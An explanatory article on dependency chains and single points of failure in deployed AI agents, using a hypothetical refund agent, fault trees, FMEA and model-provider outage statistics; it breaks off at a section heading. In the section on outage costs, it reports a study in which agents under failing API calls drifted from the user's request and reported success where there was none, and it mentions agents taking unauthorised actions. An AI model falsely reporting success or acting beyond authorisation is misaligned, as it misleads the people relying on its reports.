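# Single points of failure and dependency chains in deployed AI agents

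## What a deployed agent depends on

An AI agent is a system that uses a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text, to work through a task in several steps, calling other software and acting on the results. Companies use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, but few own every part of the agents they use. The model usually runs on the servers of a model provider, which sells access through an API, an interface that lets one program request a service from another. The provider may in turn rent those servers from a cloud company. The agent also needs logins, stored data, software packages and outside services, many of which other organizations control. A component is a single point of failure if its failure alone is enough to stop the agent from doing its job. Engineers studied such points in telephone networks and nuclear power stations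 long before language models existed, and most of their vocabulary applies to agents unchanged.

### The parts of an agent

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has a short definition of agents, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded at one of its conferences: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". The model only produces output. The harness, the software around the model, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) names four elements that every harness needs: a loop, an interface to tools, a way to manage what enters and leaves the text the model receives, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide this software in two and call the part that supplies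 tools and memory the scaffold. *SkVM* (2026) includes tools among the harness's responsibilities, and this simpler usage is adequate for examining what can break.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop. The harness first sets up the instructions and tools. It then assembles the conversation so far, sends it to the model and reads the output. If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, collects the result, checks whether the accumulated text is too long and repeats the process. The loop ends when the model produces a finished answer.

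The harness has to send the conversation history with each call because the model typically retains nothing from the previous one. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in software that connects applications to several model providers, describes this history as the model's primary input. If the harness loses its record of a half-finished task, it therefore cannot recover the task's progress from the model.

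In a December 2024 engineering post, Anthropic distinguished workflows, in which fixed code determines the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model's outputs determine it. An engineer can find a workflow's dependencies by reading its code, but an agent's are harder to find because it may use some component in only one run out of fifty.

### One refund, step by step

A hypothetical retailer runs an agent that handles refund requests. The agent reads customer email in Microsoft 365, looks up orders in a database, sends each case to one hosted model for a decision, and pays refunds through a payments company's API. The harness runs on two servers so that it can keep running if one fails.

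A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. Before the harness can read the message, the retailer's login service must recognise the agent and issue an access token, a temporary digital pass. The connector, the software that links an agent to an outside tool or data source, then uses the token to fetch the message. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such links. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents and found MCP support in 20 of them.

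The harness now sends the message, its instructions and the list of tools to a gateway, which is software that routes an agent's requests among several model providers. The retailer has signed up with only one provider, so the gateway has nowhere else to send the request. The request then crosses the internet, which requires a working name lookup to find the provider's address, an encrypted connection and a reply within the time limit. The provider's API checks the agent's key and quota, then passes the request to a server, which may be in another company's data centre. The model's output, a request to look up the order, returns along the same path.

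The harness queries the database and sends the order record to the model. The model's second output is an instruction to refund the kettle, which the harness passes to the payments API. The third is a reply to the customer, which the harness sends through the mail connector. The fourth is a report that the task is complete. The harness has made eight requests to handle this one refund: four to the model, two through the mail connector, one to the database and one to the payments API.

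Like the invented agent, real agents commonly rely on a model that somebody else runs. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in real use or in pilots, and 17 used closed models, whose trained parameters are not available to download. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

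### Chains, single points and common causes

The refund agent needs the gateway, the gateway needs the model API, the API needs the provider's servers, and the servers need a data centre with power and cooling. A sequence in which each component needs the next one in order to work is called a dependency chain. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference for the field's terms, explains how failures spread along such a chain. A fault, such as a wrong setting on a server, produces an error, which is an incorrect state inside the component. When the error affects the service the component delivers, the component has failed, and its failure is an external fault for whatever depends on it. The harness may therefore receive the same error message whether the original fault was a burnt-out power supply or a typing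 mistake in a configuration file.

Avižienis and colleagues describe a scale of dependence that runs from total dependence, where any failure of B makes A fail, to complete independence. Without the payments API, the refund agent can't pay refunds, but it can still tell customers whether their order has shipped. Avižienis and colleagues call this a partial failure, and the reduced service that remains a degraded mode. Whether a component counts as a single point of failure therefore depends on how one defines the system's job. If the job is to pay refunds, the invented agent has at least six: the login service, the mail connector, the gateway, the model, the database and the payments API. A cut set is a set of components whose joint failure stops the system, so a single point of failure is a cut set with one component. The two harness servers form a cut set of two, because the agent stops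 only if both fail.

An agent that uses a second model may still depend on the first. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model, though only 22 respondents answered that question. The interviews suggest why: some teams sent easy subtasks to cheaper models, some kept an old model running because a new one had broken their workflow, and the teams with voice agents paired a language model with a speech model. A voice agent needs both models to work, so the second adds another point of failure.

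Two servers can also fail together. Suppose both harness servers load the same digital certificate, which expires on a Sunday night. Both lose their connections at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate components fail from one shared cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has formal criteria for identifying such failures in its records. At least two components must fail through a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that links them, within a period short enough to put the system's task in doubt. Here the cause is the expiry, and the coupling mechanism is the use of the same certificate on both servers. The NRC also counts components whose defects would have made them fail if they had been needed, so a standby server with an expired certificate counts even if it was idle all night.

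Availability is the share of time in which a service works. The NRC's glossary of risk terms expresses it as the probability that a component is functional at a given moment. If the invented order database is down for 7.2 hours in a 720-hour month, its availability for that month is 99%. Avižienis and colleagues use a stricter definition, readiness for *correct* service. If the database also spent 14.4 hours serving an outdated copy of the orders, it was ready for correct service 97% of the time, but a monitor that only checks for a response would still record 99%.

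### Stopping, slowing down and responding wrongly

A dependency can fail by stopping, slowing down, or continuing to respond but wrongly. That outdated copy is an example of the third kind of failure, which is the most awkward. The division is old, and Avižienis and colleagues dist­inguish halting failures, timing errors and content errors. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) makes almost the same division in its examples of what can go wrong when an agent calls a tool: an error instead of a result, an excessive delay, or a result in the wrong format.

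| Component of the invented agent | It stops | It slows down | It responds wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login service | The agent loses its access when the current tokens expire | Tokens arrive after the harness has given up waiting | A token opens the wrong mailbox |
| Mail connector | No new requests come in | Customers hear nothing and write again | Messages arrive without their attachments |
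| Model | The loop has no next step | Refunds pile up in a queue | Outputs approve claims that the refund rules exclude |
| Order database | The agent has no proof of purchase | Every case takes longer | An order looks unrefunded after the refund has gone out |
| Payments API | Approved refunds stay unpaid | The time limit passes while a payment may still go through | The API confirms a payment that never happened |

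A stop is usually the easiest of these to notice. Slowness is harder, because a slow component looks just like a dead one from the outside until it responds. Engineers set a time limit, after which the harness treats the component as stopped. This is fairly harmless for a database query, but when a payment request times out, it is unclear whether the money has moved, and a harness that simply repeats the request may pay twice.

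A wrong response may trigger no alarm. *FailureAtlas* gives examples from the model itself. The format of its outputs can drift between versions, or a provider short of capacity can switch without notice to a compressed version or a smaller model. The API stays up in both cases. The harness can catch some of these errors, for instance by rejecting any payment instruction that lacks an order number or exceeds the price of the order. Such a check turns a wrong response into a stop, which is normally better because people notice a stop and can repair it. The check would not catch a well-formed instruction to refund the wrong customer.

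### Why the same outage costs an agent more than a chatbot

A chatbot needs the model once for each reply, and a person reads the reply. The refund agent needs eight successful requests in a row. If each request succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, all eight succeed only about 92% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so the actual rate may differ, but more calls still give a task more chances to fail.

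A ten-minute outage affects only the chatbot users who write during those ten minutes, but it affects every agent task under way, including one that began three hours earlier. It is less clear how many agents run for hours. In the latest count, Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Their data end in November 2025, and Reid and colleagues describe agents' capabilities as rising rapidly since late 2024, so longer runs have probably become more common.

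Agents have one advantage, which is that many can wait out a short outage if their harness recognises it and has kept a record of the task. In the same survey, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had agents that could work in the background. The customer with the cracked kettle, for example, will not notice if the refund goes out an hour later.

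Staufer and colleagues observe that agents can cause harm directly, whereas chatbots often cause it when users act on what they read. An outage that would only cut a chat reply short can, during a refund, leave a payment without a confirmation. There may also be nobody watching. Six of the 30 agents in their study can, once deployed, start work in response to an event such as a new email, with no human involved while the task runs. The model's own outputs can make a failure worse. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), a test of agents on realistic and imperfect interfaces, found that when calls failed, agents often retried for too long, drifted from the user's request and reported success where there was none. A wrong result also stays in the history that the harness sends with each later call, so an early mistake can affect every later step.

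### Stopping an agent on purpose

The component whose failure stops an agent is often also the place where someone can stop it deliberately. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish an outage, which results from a failure, from a shutdown, which someone with the authority to do so orders intentionally. The two can be indistinguishable from elsewhere in the chain. If the invented agent starts paying refunds to fraudsters, an employee can revoke its key to the payments API. This prevents further payments, but the agent may keep promising refunds by email. Revoking the key to the model stops the agent's loop, but not a payment already on its way.

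Such places matter because purpose-built controls are patchy. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

The model provider, like the retailer, can shut off the agent. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists a provider's use policies and its schedule for retiring models among the risks of relying on one company, and it counts a sudden policy change, like an API outage, as an interruption of access. Signing up with a second provider would protect the retailer against both kinds of interruption, but revoking one model key would no longer stop the agent. The retailer would have to revoke two keys or put the off switch somewhere both routes pass through,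 such as the gateway or the payments API.

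## Mapping the dependencies and finding the single points

The six single points listed for the refund agent came from following one customer's message through the system. That method misses any component the message didn't need. A fuller map takes more work, but a spreadsheet and a drawing are enough for a system of this size. The engineer lists the components, draws which depend on which, records who owns each one and what could replace it, repeats this for the suppliers, and works out which failures, alone or together, would stop the agent.

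### Listing the components and drawing the graph

The engineer first lists the dependencies in the configuration, which includes the harness's settings and list of tools, the software packages it installs, and the keys, certificates and network addresses it uses. This list usually contains tools that nobody has used for months, and it lacks anything that a connector or package contacts without an entry in the settings. The engineer therefore compares it with traces, which are timed records of the calls the system made while handling real requests. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites experimental conventions for labelling model calls and agent steps in traces, which should make records from different software easier to combine.

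A handful of traces is too few to reliably reveal dependencies the agent rarely uses. If the agent needs a currency converter in only one run out of fifty, and the runs are independent, fifty traces have about a 36% chance of missing it. It takes about 150 traces to reduce that chance to 5%.

The next step is to draw a dependency graph, in which each component is a node and an arrow runs from each component to whatever it needs. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines the supply chain behind language models as a set of components and the dependencies between them. It distinguishes five kinds of component (computational resources, tools, datasets, models and applications) and nine kinds of dependency. Its graph covers how developers build models as well as how they run them, so some of its arrows don't matter during an outage. For example, the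 refund agent keeps working if the company that supplied the model's training data goes bankrupt. The paper also lists no arrow from computational resources directly to applications, although the refund agent's harness needs its two servers. For resilience, a simple test for whether to draw an arrow from A to B is whether A would stop, slow down or go wrong if B failed today.

For each node, the engineer records its owner, its substitute and the time needed to switch. The invented retailer's record might look like this:

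| Component | Owner | What it needs | Substitute | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Retailer | Server A or server B | The other server | Seconds |
| Certificate on both servers | Retailer | The company that issues it | A new certificate | Two hours |
| Login service | Outside supplier | Supplier's servers | None | Weeks |
| Mail connector | Outside developer | Login service, Microsoft 365 | Another developer's connector | Three days |
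| Gateway | Retailer | Internet connection | Direct link to the model provider | Ten minutes |
| Model | Model provider | Provider's cloud company | Another provider's model | Two weeks |
| Order database | Retailer | Storage and a server | Last night's backup | Four hours |
| Payments API | Payments company | Banks | Another payments company | Months |

A substitute only helps if switching to it takes less time than the job can be delayed. The retailer can bypass a broken gateway in ten minutes if someone is awake to do it. It can't replace the payments company during an outage, even if other companies offer the same service.

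The engineer then maps each supplier's own dependencies. The engineer can find some of them in contracts, status pages and the lists of subcontractors that many suppliers publish for data-protection reasons, and has to ask the supplier about the rest. Each further level is harder to map, because the retailer has no contract with its suppliers' suppliers. But even one level down, the engineer may find that two apparently separate components share a dependency.

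### Finding the cut sets with a fault tree

Unlike a dependency graph, a fault tree distinguishes between needing both of two components and needing either one. Bell Laboratories introduced the method in the early 1960s. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, dates it to 1961 and says it was first used on a missile launch control system, while *JFTA-Bench* (2026) gives 1962 and credits Boeing with turning it into a practical tool for calculation. The method now has an international standard, IEC 61025.

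The failure under study, called the top event, is at the top of the tree. Basic events, the failures that the analyst doesn't break down further, are at the bottom. Gates connect the levels. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

For the refund agent, the top event is "the agent cannot pay refunds". Below it is an OR gate with seven inputs: failures of the login service, the mail connector, the gateway, the order database, the payments API, the model and the harness. The model and the harness have gates of their own, and the other five inputs are basic events. The model fails if either the provider's own service or the provider's cloud fails, so its gate is an OR gate. The harness fails only if server A and server B both fail, so its gate is an AND gate. Each server fails if its hardware fails or if the servers'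 shared certificate expires.

A cut set is minimal if removing any event from it leaves a set that no longer stops the system. Jahanian explains MOCUS, a standard algorithm for finding minimal cut sets. It starts with the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs, putting each input of an OR gate on its own row and all the inputs of an AND gate on one row. Once only basic events remain, it deletes every row that contains all the events of a smaller row.

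On the refund agent, the top gate produces seven rows. The row for the model splits into two, one for the provider's service and one for its cloud. The row for the harness becomes "server A fails and server B fails", which expands into four rows:

- hardware A and hardware B
- hardware A and the certificate
- the certificate and hardware B
- the certificate and the certificate, which is just the certificate

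A certificate failure alone is enough to stop the agent, so the two rows that combine it with a hardware failure can be removed. The final list has eight single points and one pair, the hardware of the two servers. The single points are the five basic events directly under the top gate, the provider's service, its cloud and the certificate. Jahanian's own example is an industrial safety system with three sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves. Its seven minimal cut sets are all pairs, so it has no single point of failure.

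Engineers can attach probabilities to the basic events, but the list of cut sets is useful without them. The tree also helps engineers establish why an outage happened. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows how minimal cut sets lead to causes in a precise logical sense.

### What a second model provider changes

Suppose the retailer signs up with a second provider. The model's branch of the tree now has an AND gate at its top, because the agent loses its model only if both providers fail. How much this reduces the risk depends on where the second provider runs its servers.

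| | One provider | Two providers, same cloud | Two providers, separate clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single points in the supply of the model | The provider's service; its cloud | The shared cloud | None |
| Other single points | Login service, mail connector, gateway, database, payments API, certificate | The same six | The same six |
| Pairs | Servers A and B | Servers A and B; providers 1 and 2 | Servers A and B; providers 1 and 2; provider 1 and cloud 2; cloud 1 and provider 2; clouds 1 and 2 |
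| Total | 8 single points, 1 pair | 7 single points, 2 pairs | 6 single points, 5 pairs |

Putting the models on separate clouds gives the retailer eleven cut sets, compared with nine on a shared cloud. This is still an improvement, because a cut set with two components causes an outage only if both fail. Six single points of failure remain whatever the retailer does about models, including the gateway, which has to carry out the switch between them.

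The table assumes that the gateway always detects a failed provider. It may not, for instance if the API keeps responding with useless output. The analyst can add a basic event, "the switch fails". If the providers run on separate clouds, this event produces two more pairs: a failed switch with a failure of the first provider's service, and a failed switch with a failure of that provider's cloud.

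The wording of the top event also affects which components count as single points. If the top event is "the agent cannot pay refunds for more than an hour", the gateway is no longer a single point, because the retailer can bypass it in ten minutes. The database is still one, because restoring the backup takes four hours.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Fault tree analysis starts from one failure and works down to its causes. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst takes one component at a time, lists the ways it can fail, and traces each one up to its effect on the system. The method is also old. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* cites a US Department of Defense procedure from 1980.

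*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts FMEA to AI. For each failure mode, the analyst records the causes, the signs that could reveal it, and the controls that would prevent it or limit the damage. The paper's main addition is to divide failures into four levels: failures of a technical component, failures of the agent's loop (such as endless retries or a skipped check), unacceptable conduct by the agent (such as taking an action nobody authorised), and failures of a whole network of agents or its oversight. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed, so a fault tree built only from component outages would omit this failure.

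Part of an FMEA for the invented refund agent might look like this:

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | How the retailer finds out | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database serves an old copy of the orders | Copying between two databases has stopped | A customer gets two refunds for one order | The monthly accounts don't balance | Check the payments company's records before paying |
| Payment goes through but the confirmation is lost | Network fault | The harness repeats the request and pays twice | A bank statement | Put the same reference number on every repeat |
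| Mail connector drops photographs | New version of the connector | The agent refuses valid claims | Complaints rise | Hold any message that mentions a missing attachment |
| Gateway switches to the second model | The first provider is slow | Similar claims get different decisions | A log of which model handled each case | Test both models on past claims |
| Certificate expires | Nobody is responsible for renewing it | Refunds stop | Immediately | Send a warning a month earlier |

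Only the certificate's expiry is in the fault tree, because in the other four rows the agent can still pay refunds. In two of those four, it pays too many.

FMEA, in turn, can miss combinations of failures. The row for a hardware failure on server A would list server B as the backup, and the row for server B would list server A. Both rows are correct, but neither covers the loss of both servers. Analysts therefore often use the methods together, and a serious effect found through FMEA can become the top event of a new fault tree. For "the agent pays a refund twice", one minimal cut set has three events: the confirmation is lost, the harness repeats the request, and the payments company doesn't recognise the repeat. The retailer can break that combination by preventing any one of them.

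### When one agent's output is the next one's premise

The refund agent works alone, but some companies divide a job among several agents. Each agent then depends on the others to be available and to produce correct outputs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), which predates their work on controls, examines systems in which one organisation configures all the agents.

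The report describes a fictional manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent then places rush orders for materials to make 105,000 units, a planning agent reorganises the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. All four agents are running, and the last three respond correctly to the number they receive. A human colleague might have questioned the number, but according to the report, an agent typically accepts another agent's output as "a valid premise".

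The report identifies six failure modes:

- Cascading reliability failures, in which an error passes from agent to agent and grows, as in the factory.
- Communication failures between agents. In one example, a power-grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning intact but fragile, and a second agent announces to the public that normal service has resumed.
- Monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs.
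- Conformity bias, in which agents repeat one another's error until it looks like a consensus.
- Deficient theory of mind, in which an agent's actions take no account of what other agents know or will do. One agent orders extra stock for an expected surge in demand while another raises the price so far that the demand disappears.
- Mixed motive dynamics, in which agents with different targets work against each other.

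Monoculture collapse is a common-cause failure, and it can defeat the safeguard of having one agent check another. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent, built on the same model, to check the first one's decisions. A wrong refund requires both agents to err, so their errors are joined by an AND gate. But "the model misreads this type of receipt" belongs under both inputs, so it remains a single point of failure, as the certificate did. Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments in which agents built on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together. A few lines of ordinary code that compare each refund with the price of the order don't share the model's weaknesses, although they need the database. Reid and colleagues add that a judge, an agent that decides between the others' proposals, can also become a single point of failure.

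For cascading failures, they recommend breaking a complete workflow into steps to find where one agent's failure could spread or block the rest. The analyst then lists the minimum abilities each role needs, considers which errors would do the most harm, compares the roles with what a human employee would need to be able to do, and looks for functions that only one agent can perform. In the factory example, the team would feed the forecasting agent the same figure in several formats and count the errors. It would also insert the false 105K into an isolated copy of the system, add up what the error costs by the end of the chain, and time how long a manager takes to trace it back to the chart.

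To check for monoculture, the analyst first establishes whether the agents share a base model, training data or instructions, then gives them all the same unfamiliar cases and measures how similar their outputs are. Reid and colleagues warn that these scores can overstate diversity, since two agents may express the same idea in different words. They recommend testing in stages, from simulations to an isolated test environment, a limited pilot and finally full use with monitoring. They also suggest multiplying a failure rate found in simulation by a safety factor. With a factor of three, a simulated rate of 1% becomes a planning figure of 3%. The size of the factor is a matter of judgement, as is much else here, because the report's examples are fictional and they acknowledge that they had little data on real failures.

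### What developers report

Bug reports supply some of that data. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 GitHub projects. They used a language model to narrow these to 2,335, then reviewed those by hand and kept the 944 that concerned multi-agent systems. From these they extracted 540 causes.

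| Cause | Count | Share of the 540 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 159 | 29.4% |
| Tool integration | 63 | 11.7% |
| Memory | 60 | 11.1% |
| Dependencies | 25 | 4.6% |
| Database | 11 | 2.0% |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 1.1% |
| Eight other categories | 216 | 40.0% |

Dependency problems here are missing, mismatched or incompatible modules and APIs. In one case, upgrading the tool Flowise broke workflows built with an earlier version. In an infrastructure case, a company's network rules kept its agents from reaching outside AI providers.

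Dependencies may cause more than 5% of failures, because the study counts bug reports, and a company whose model provider is down has little reason to report a bug in its agent software. Rehman and colleagues also split up failures that a dependency map would group together. They count the failure of a correctly connected outside tool as a workflow problem and a timeout as a performance problem. The figure of 25 is slightly uncertain too, because the paper gives the same report of a missing package both as an example of what the manual review excluded and as its example of a dependency problem. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that incident reports without a measure of exposure, such as hours of use or number of calls, can support a list of causes but not a failure rate. The study's cases are therefore good candidates for rows in an FMEA, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often those failures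 will happen.

### How maps go wrong

Traces of ordinary requests leave out whatever a system needs only to start up or recover. Suppose each of the retailer's harness servers downloads packages from a public registry and fetches its keys from a separate store when it starts. Neither step appears in the trace of a refund. If a power cut restarts both servers while the registry is down, the agent will stay down after the power returns. Recovery can even be circular, as when an engineer has to log in through the broken login service to repair it. The retailer can find such dependencies by tracing a start from an empty server and a restoration from backup.

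Another common mistake is to draw a shared supplier twice under different names. The formal definition in *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) allows one event to feed several gates, so a fault tree need not be a tree in the strict sense. The analyst should therefore draw a shared cloud once and connect it to everything that needs it. Suppose the retailer has two model providers on separate clouds and then discovers that its order database runs in the first provider's cloud. That cloud is a seventh single point of failure, because the retailer loses the database if it fails, even if the second model still works. Competing model providers sometimes share a cloud as well.

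Some suppliers won't disclose what they use. Leaving that part of the map blank amounts to assuming that the supplier depends on nothing. It is better to find the cut sets twice, once assuming the unknown component is shared and once assuming it is separate. For the retailer's two model providers, assuming they share a cloud adds one single point of failure, the cloud itself. If that would affect the choice of provider, the retailer can make disclosure a condition of the contract.

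Even a full answer goes out of date when the supplier moves its servers. Pan, Hong and Xie advise documenting every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold. The map can become outdated in the same way, so each supplier's answer on it should be dated.

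## Outages at model providers

The two events on the model provider's side of the refund agent's fault tree are a failure of the provider's own service and a failure of the provider's cloud. The retailer can't prevent either, but it can estimate how often they happen from the availability figures and incident logs that the large providers publish on their status pages.

### The published figures in hours

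OpenAI and Anthropic usually report availability over the previous 90 days, so each tenth of a percentage point below 100% represents about 2.2 hours without service. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, the 90-day figure in early September 2026 was 99.94% for OpenAI's APIs and 99.5% for Anthropic's, equivalent to 1.3 and 10.8 hours without service.

OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% uptime for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026. On 26 November the company reported 99.97%, which is 39 minutes of downtime if the figure still covers 90 days. Anthropic's reported API uptime rose from 99.17% on 10 June (Anthropic, 2026) to 99.46% on 26 August.

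| Service | Date of the figure | Availability | Time lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
| | 4 September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| | 26 November 2026 | 99.97% | 39 minutes |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 hours |
| | 4 September 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| | 26 November 2026 | 99.26% | 16.0 hours |
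| Anthropic's API | 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| | 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| | 4 September 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| Claude's chat service | 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 hours |
| | 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |
| | 4 September 2026 | 99.4% | 13.0 hours |

Both chatbots have worse outage records than the APIs from the same companies. Agents normally use the API, so a retailer will overestimate its risk if it relies on news stories about ChatGPT. The August and September figures for Anthropic share 81 of their 90 days, so their agreement is not very informative. The June and September figures cover periods that barely overlap, so the gap between them reflects a difference between two quarters.

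### Reading a status page

The hours in the table are not hours in which every request failed. Status pages distinguish a major outage, which affects most of a service's users, from a partial outage, which affects a smaller share. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, give the formula that providers such as OpenAI used to combine them:

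scaled outage time = major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes

Availability is the share of the period left after subtracting outage time, with partial outages counted at 30% of their length. Between July 2023 and August 2024, Anthropic's API had 1,675 minutes of outage, all partial. These counted as 502 minutes, for an availability of 99.92%. If they counted in full, availability would be 99.72%, which is the correct figure for a customer whose requests all failed during those minutes.

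OpenAI's status page now runs on software from incident.io and gives no weighting next to its percentages, so the factor of 0.3 may be out of date. The formula may also leave out some incidents entirely. OpenAI's *Elevated Error and Latency for API* (2025) records more than six hours of errors and delays one night in August under the label "degraded performance". The formula has no term for degraded performance, so under a strict reading those hours do not lower the reported uptime.

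The figure for a group of services can also understate the reliability of each service in it. OpenAI's November figure for ChatGPT as a whole, 99.26%, is lower than the figure for any of its 16 components, the lowest of which is 99.55%, so it cannot be an average of them. The components' shortfalls from 100% add up to about 0.8 percentage points, close to the group's 0.74, so the group most likely counts as impaired whenever any one component is. The figure for the component a customer uses is therefore more informative than the group's. Chat Completions and Responses, two of the interfaces through which developers use OpenAI's models, were each at 99.995%, or less than seven minutes of impairment in 90 days.

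Even the availability figure for a single component is an average. OpenAI notes that its percentages combine all customer tiers, models and error types, and that an individual customer's availability may differ. A company that uses only one model could lose access to it for a whole afternoon with little change in the average.

Notices also arrive late. An outage at Anthropic on 28 April 2026 began at 17:34 UTC, and *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (Anthropic, 2026) shows the first notice at 17:41. The company's log for November (Anthropic, 2026) lists one outage that began at 07:32, with the first notice at 07:49. Another outage that month lasted 14 minutes, and the notice appeared ten minutes in. On 10 November, "overloaded" errors lasted four minutes, and the only notice described the problem as already over. An agent that waits for the status page before it switches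 models may not switch until a short outage is nearly or already over.

Users often report problems before the provider does, but less precisely. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* reported that Downdetector, a website that collects complaints from the public, dated the start of a ChatGPT problem on 1 December 2026 to seven minutes before OpenAI's notice. Earlier that day, OpenAI had a fault in the dashboards that show customers their API usage. The models worked normally, yet more than 80% of the complaints at the time were about ChatGPT.

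Independent trackers don't resolve the question, because many of them only repackage the official notices. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) counts 226 of October's 744 hours, or 30%, in which OpenAI had any incident open, however small. APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude Down?* put Claude's uptime at 85% over the 90 days to late October, and its list includes an incident on Anthropic's developer console that stayed open for more than six days. Such numbers overstate the risk to an agent about as much as a scaled average can understate it. The retailer's best record is its own log of every model call, with the time, the model, the delay and any error code.

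### How long incidents last and when they come

Chu and colleagues collected every outage and incident report that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published up to 31 August 2024, covering eight services. They measured resolution time from an incident's first notice to its last, and time between failures from the start of one incident to the start of the next. Models were older and traffic was lower then, so the results are best treated as historical.

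| Service | Median time between failures | Mean time between failures | Median time to resolve | Mean time to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 2.0 days | 5.6 days | 1.2 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Anthropic's API | 2.1 days | 5.2 days | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| ChatGPT | 2.0 days | 4.0 days | 1.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude | 1.7 days | 4.8 days | 0.9 hours | 3.2 hours |

Incident frequency and resolution time can overstate how long a service is unavailable. OpenAI's API had an incident every 5.6 days that took 2.6 hours to resolve, which would mean 98.1% availability if the API were fully down throughout each incident. Its average availability by scaled minutes was 99.82%. Many incidents caused only a partial outage or none, and resolution time includes the period when engineers confirm that a repair has worked. That checking took up 60% of the resolution time for OpenAI's API,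 so a service may be usable again well before its provider closes the incident.

The means are much higher than the medians because a few incidents lasted much longer than the rest. Of OpenAI's incidents, 74% ended within three hours and 92% within ten, but 6% lasted more than a day. An incident that had passed three hours therefore had about a 30% chance of passing ten, and one that had passed ten had nearly an 80% chance of lasting more than a day. The longer an incident has lasted, the less reason there is to assume it will end soon. The very long ones may have been minor faults that nobody hurried to fix.

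Recent durations seem similar, although the figures for OpenAI vary widely. APIStatus.watch lists 1 hour 11 minutes for a typical Claude incident between July and October 2026. For OpenAI, International Business Times cites the tracker IsDown, which recorded 45 incidents in the 90 days to late October, with a median of just under two hours. Pingoru recorded 106 in the 90 days to mid-November and lists eight hours as typical. The two periods differ by only a few weeks, so the trackers probably define incidents differently.

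Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were significantly more common on weekdays than at weekends, and they peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Chu and colleagues link the weekday pattern to work use of these services. The peak coincides with office hours for an American retailer, but in London it runs from 16:00 to midnight, when the people who could respond are going home. Either way, an agent that is busiest on weekday afternoons will probably lose a larger share of its tasks than expected from the published percentage.

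The study also found that services from the same company often had outages on the same day. Anthropic's API had an outage on 24 of the 29 days when Claude's chat service had one. Staff who plan to paste customers' emails into a chatbot while the API is down should therefore use a different company's chatbot.

Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different companies and suggested that customers use one provider as a backup for another. Their data support this well for the APIs. OpenAI's API had an outage on only one of the 25 days when Anthropic's did, and chance alone would predict about two. The data are less clear for the chatbots, as ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude did, and its overall rate would predict about three. These numbers are too small to prove a link, and two outages on the same day may be many hours apart. The data also predate 3 September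 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all failed within hours of one another.

### Whether outages are becoming more common

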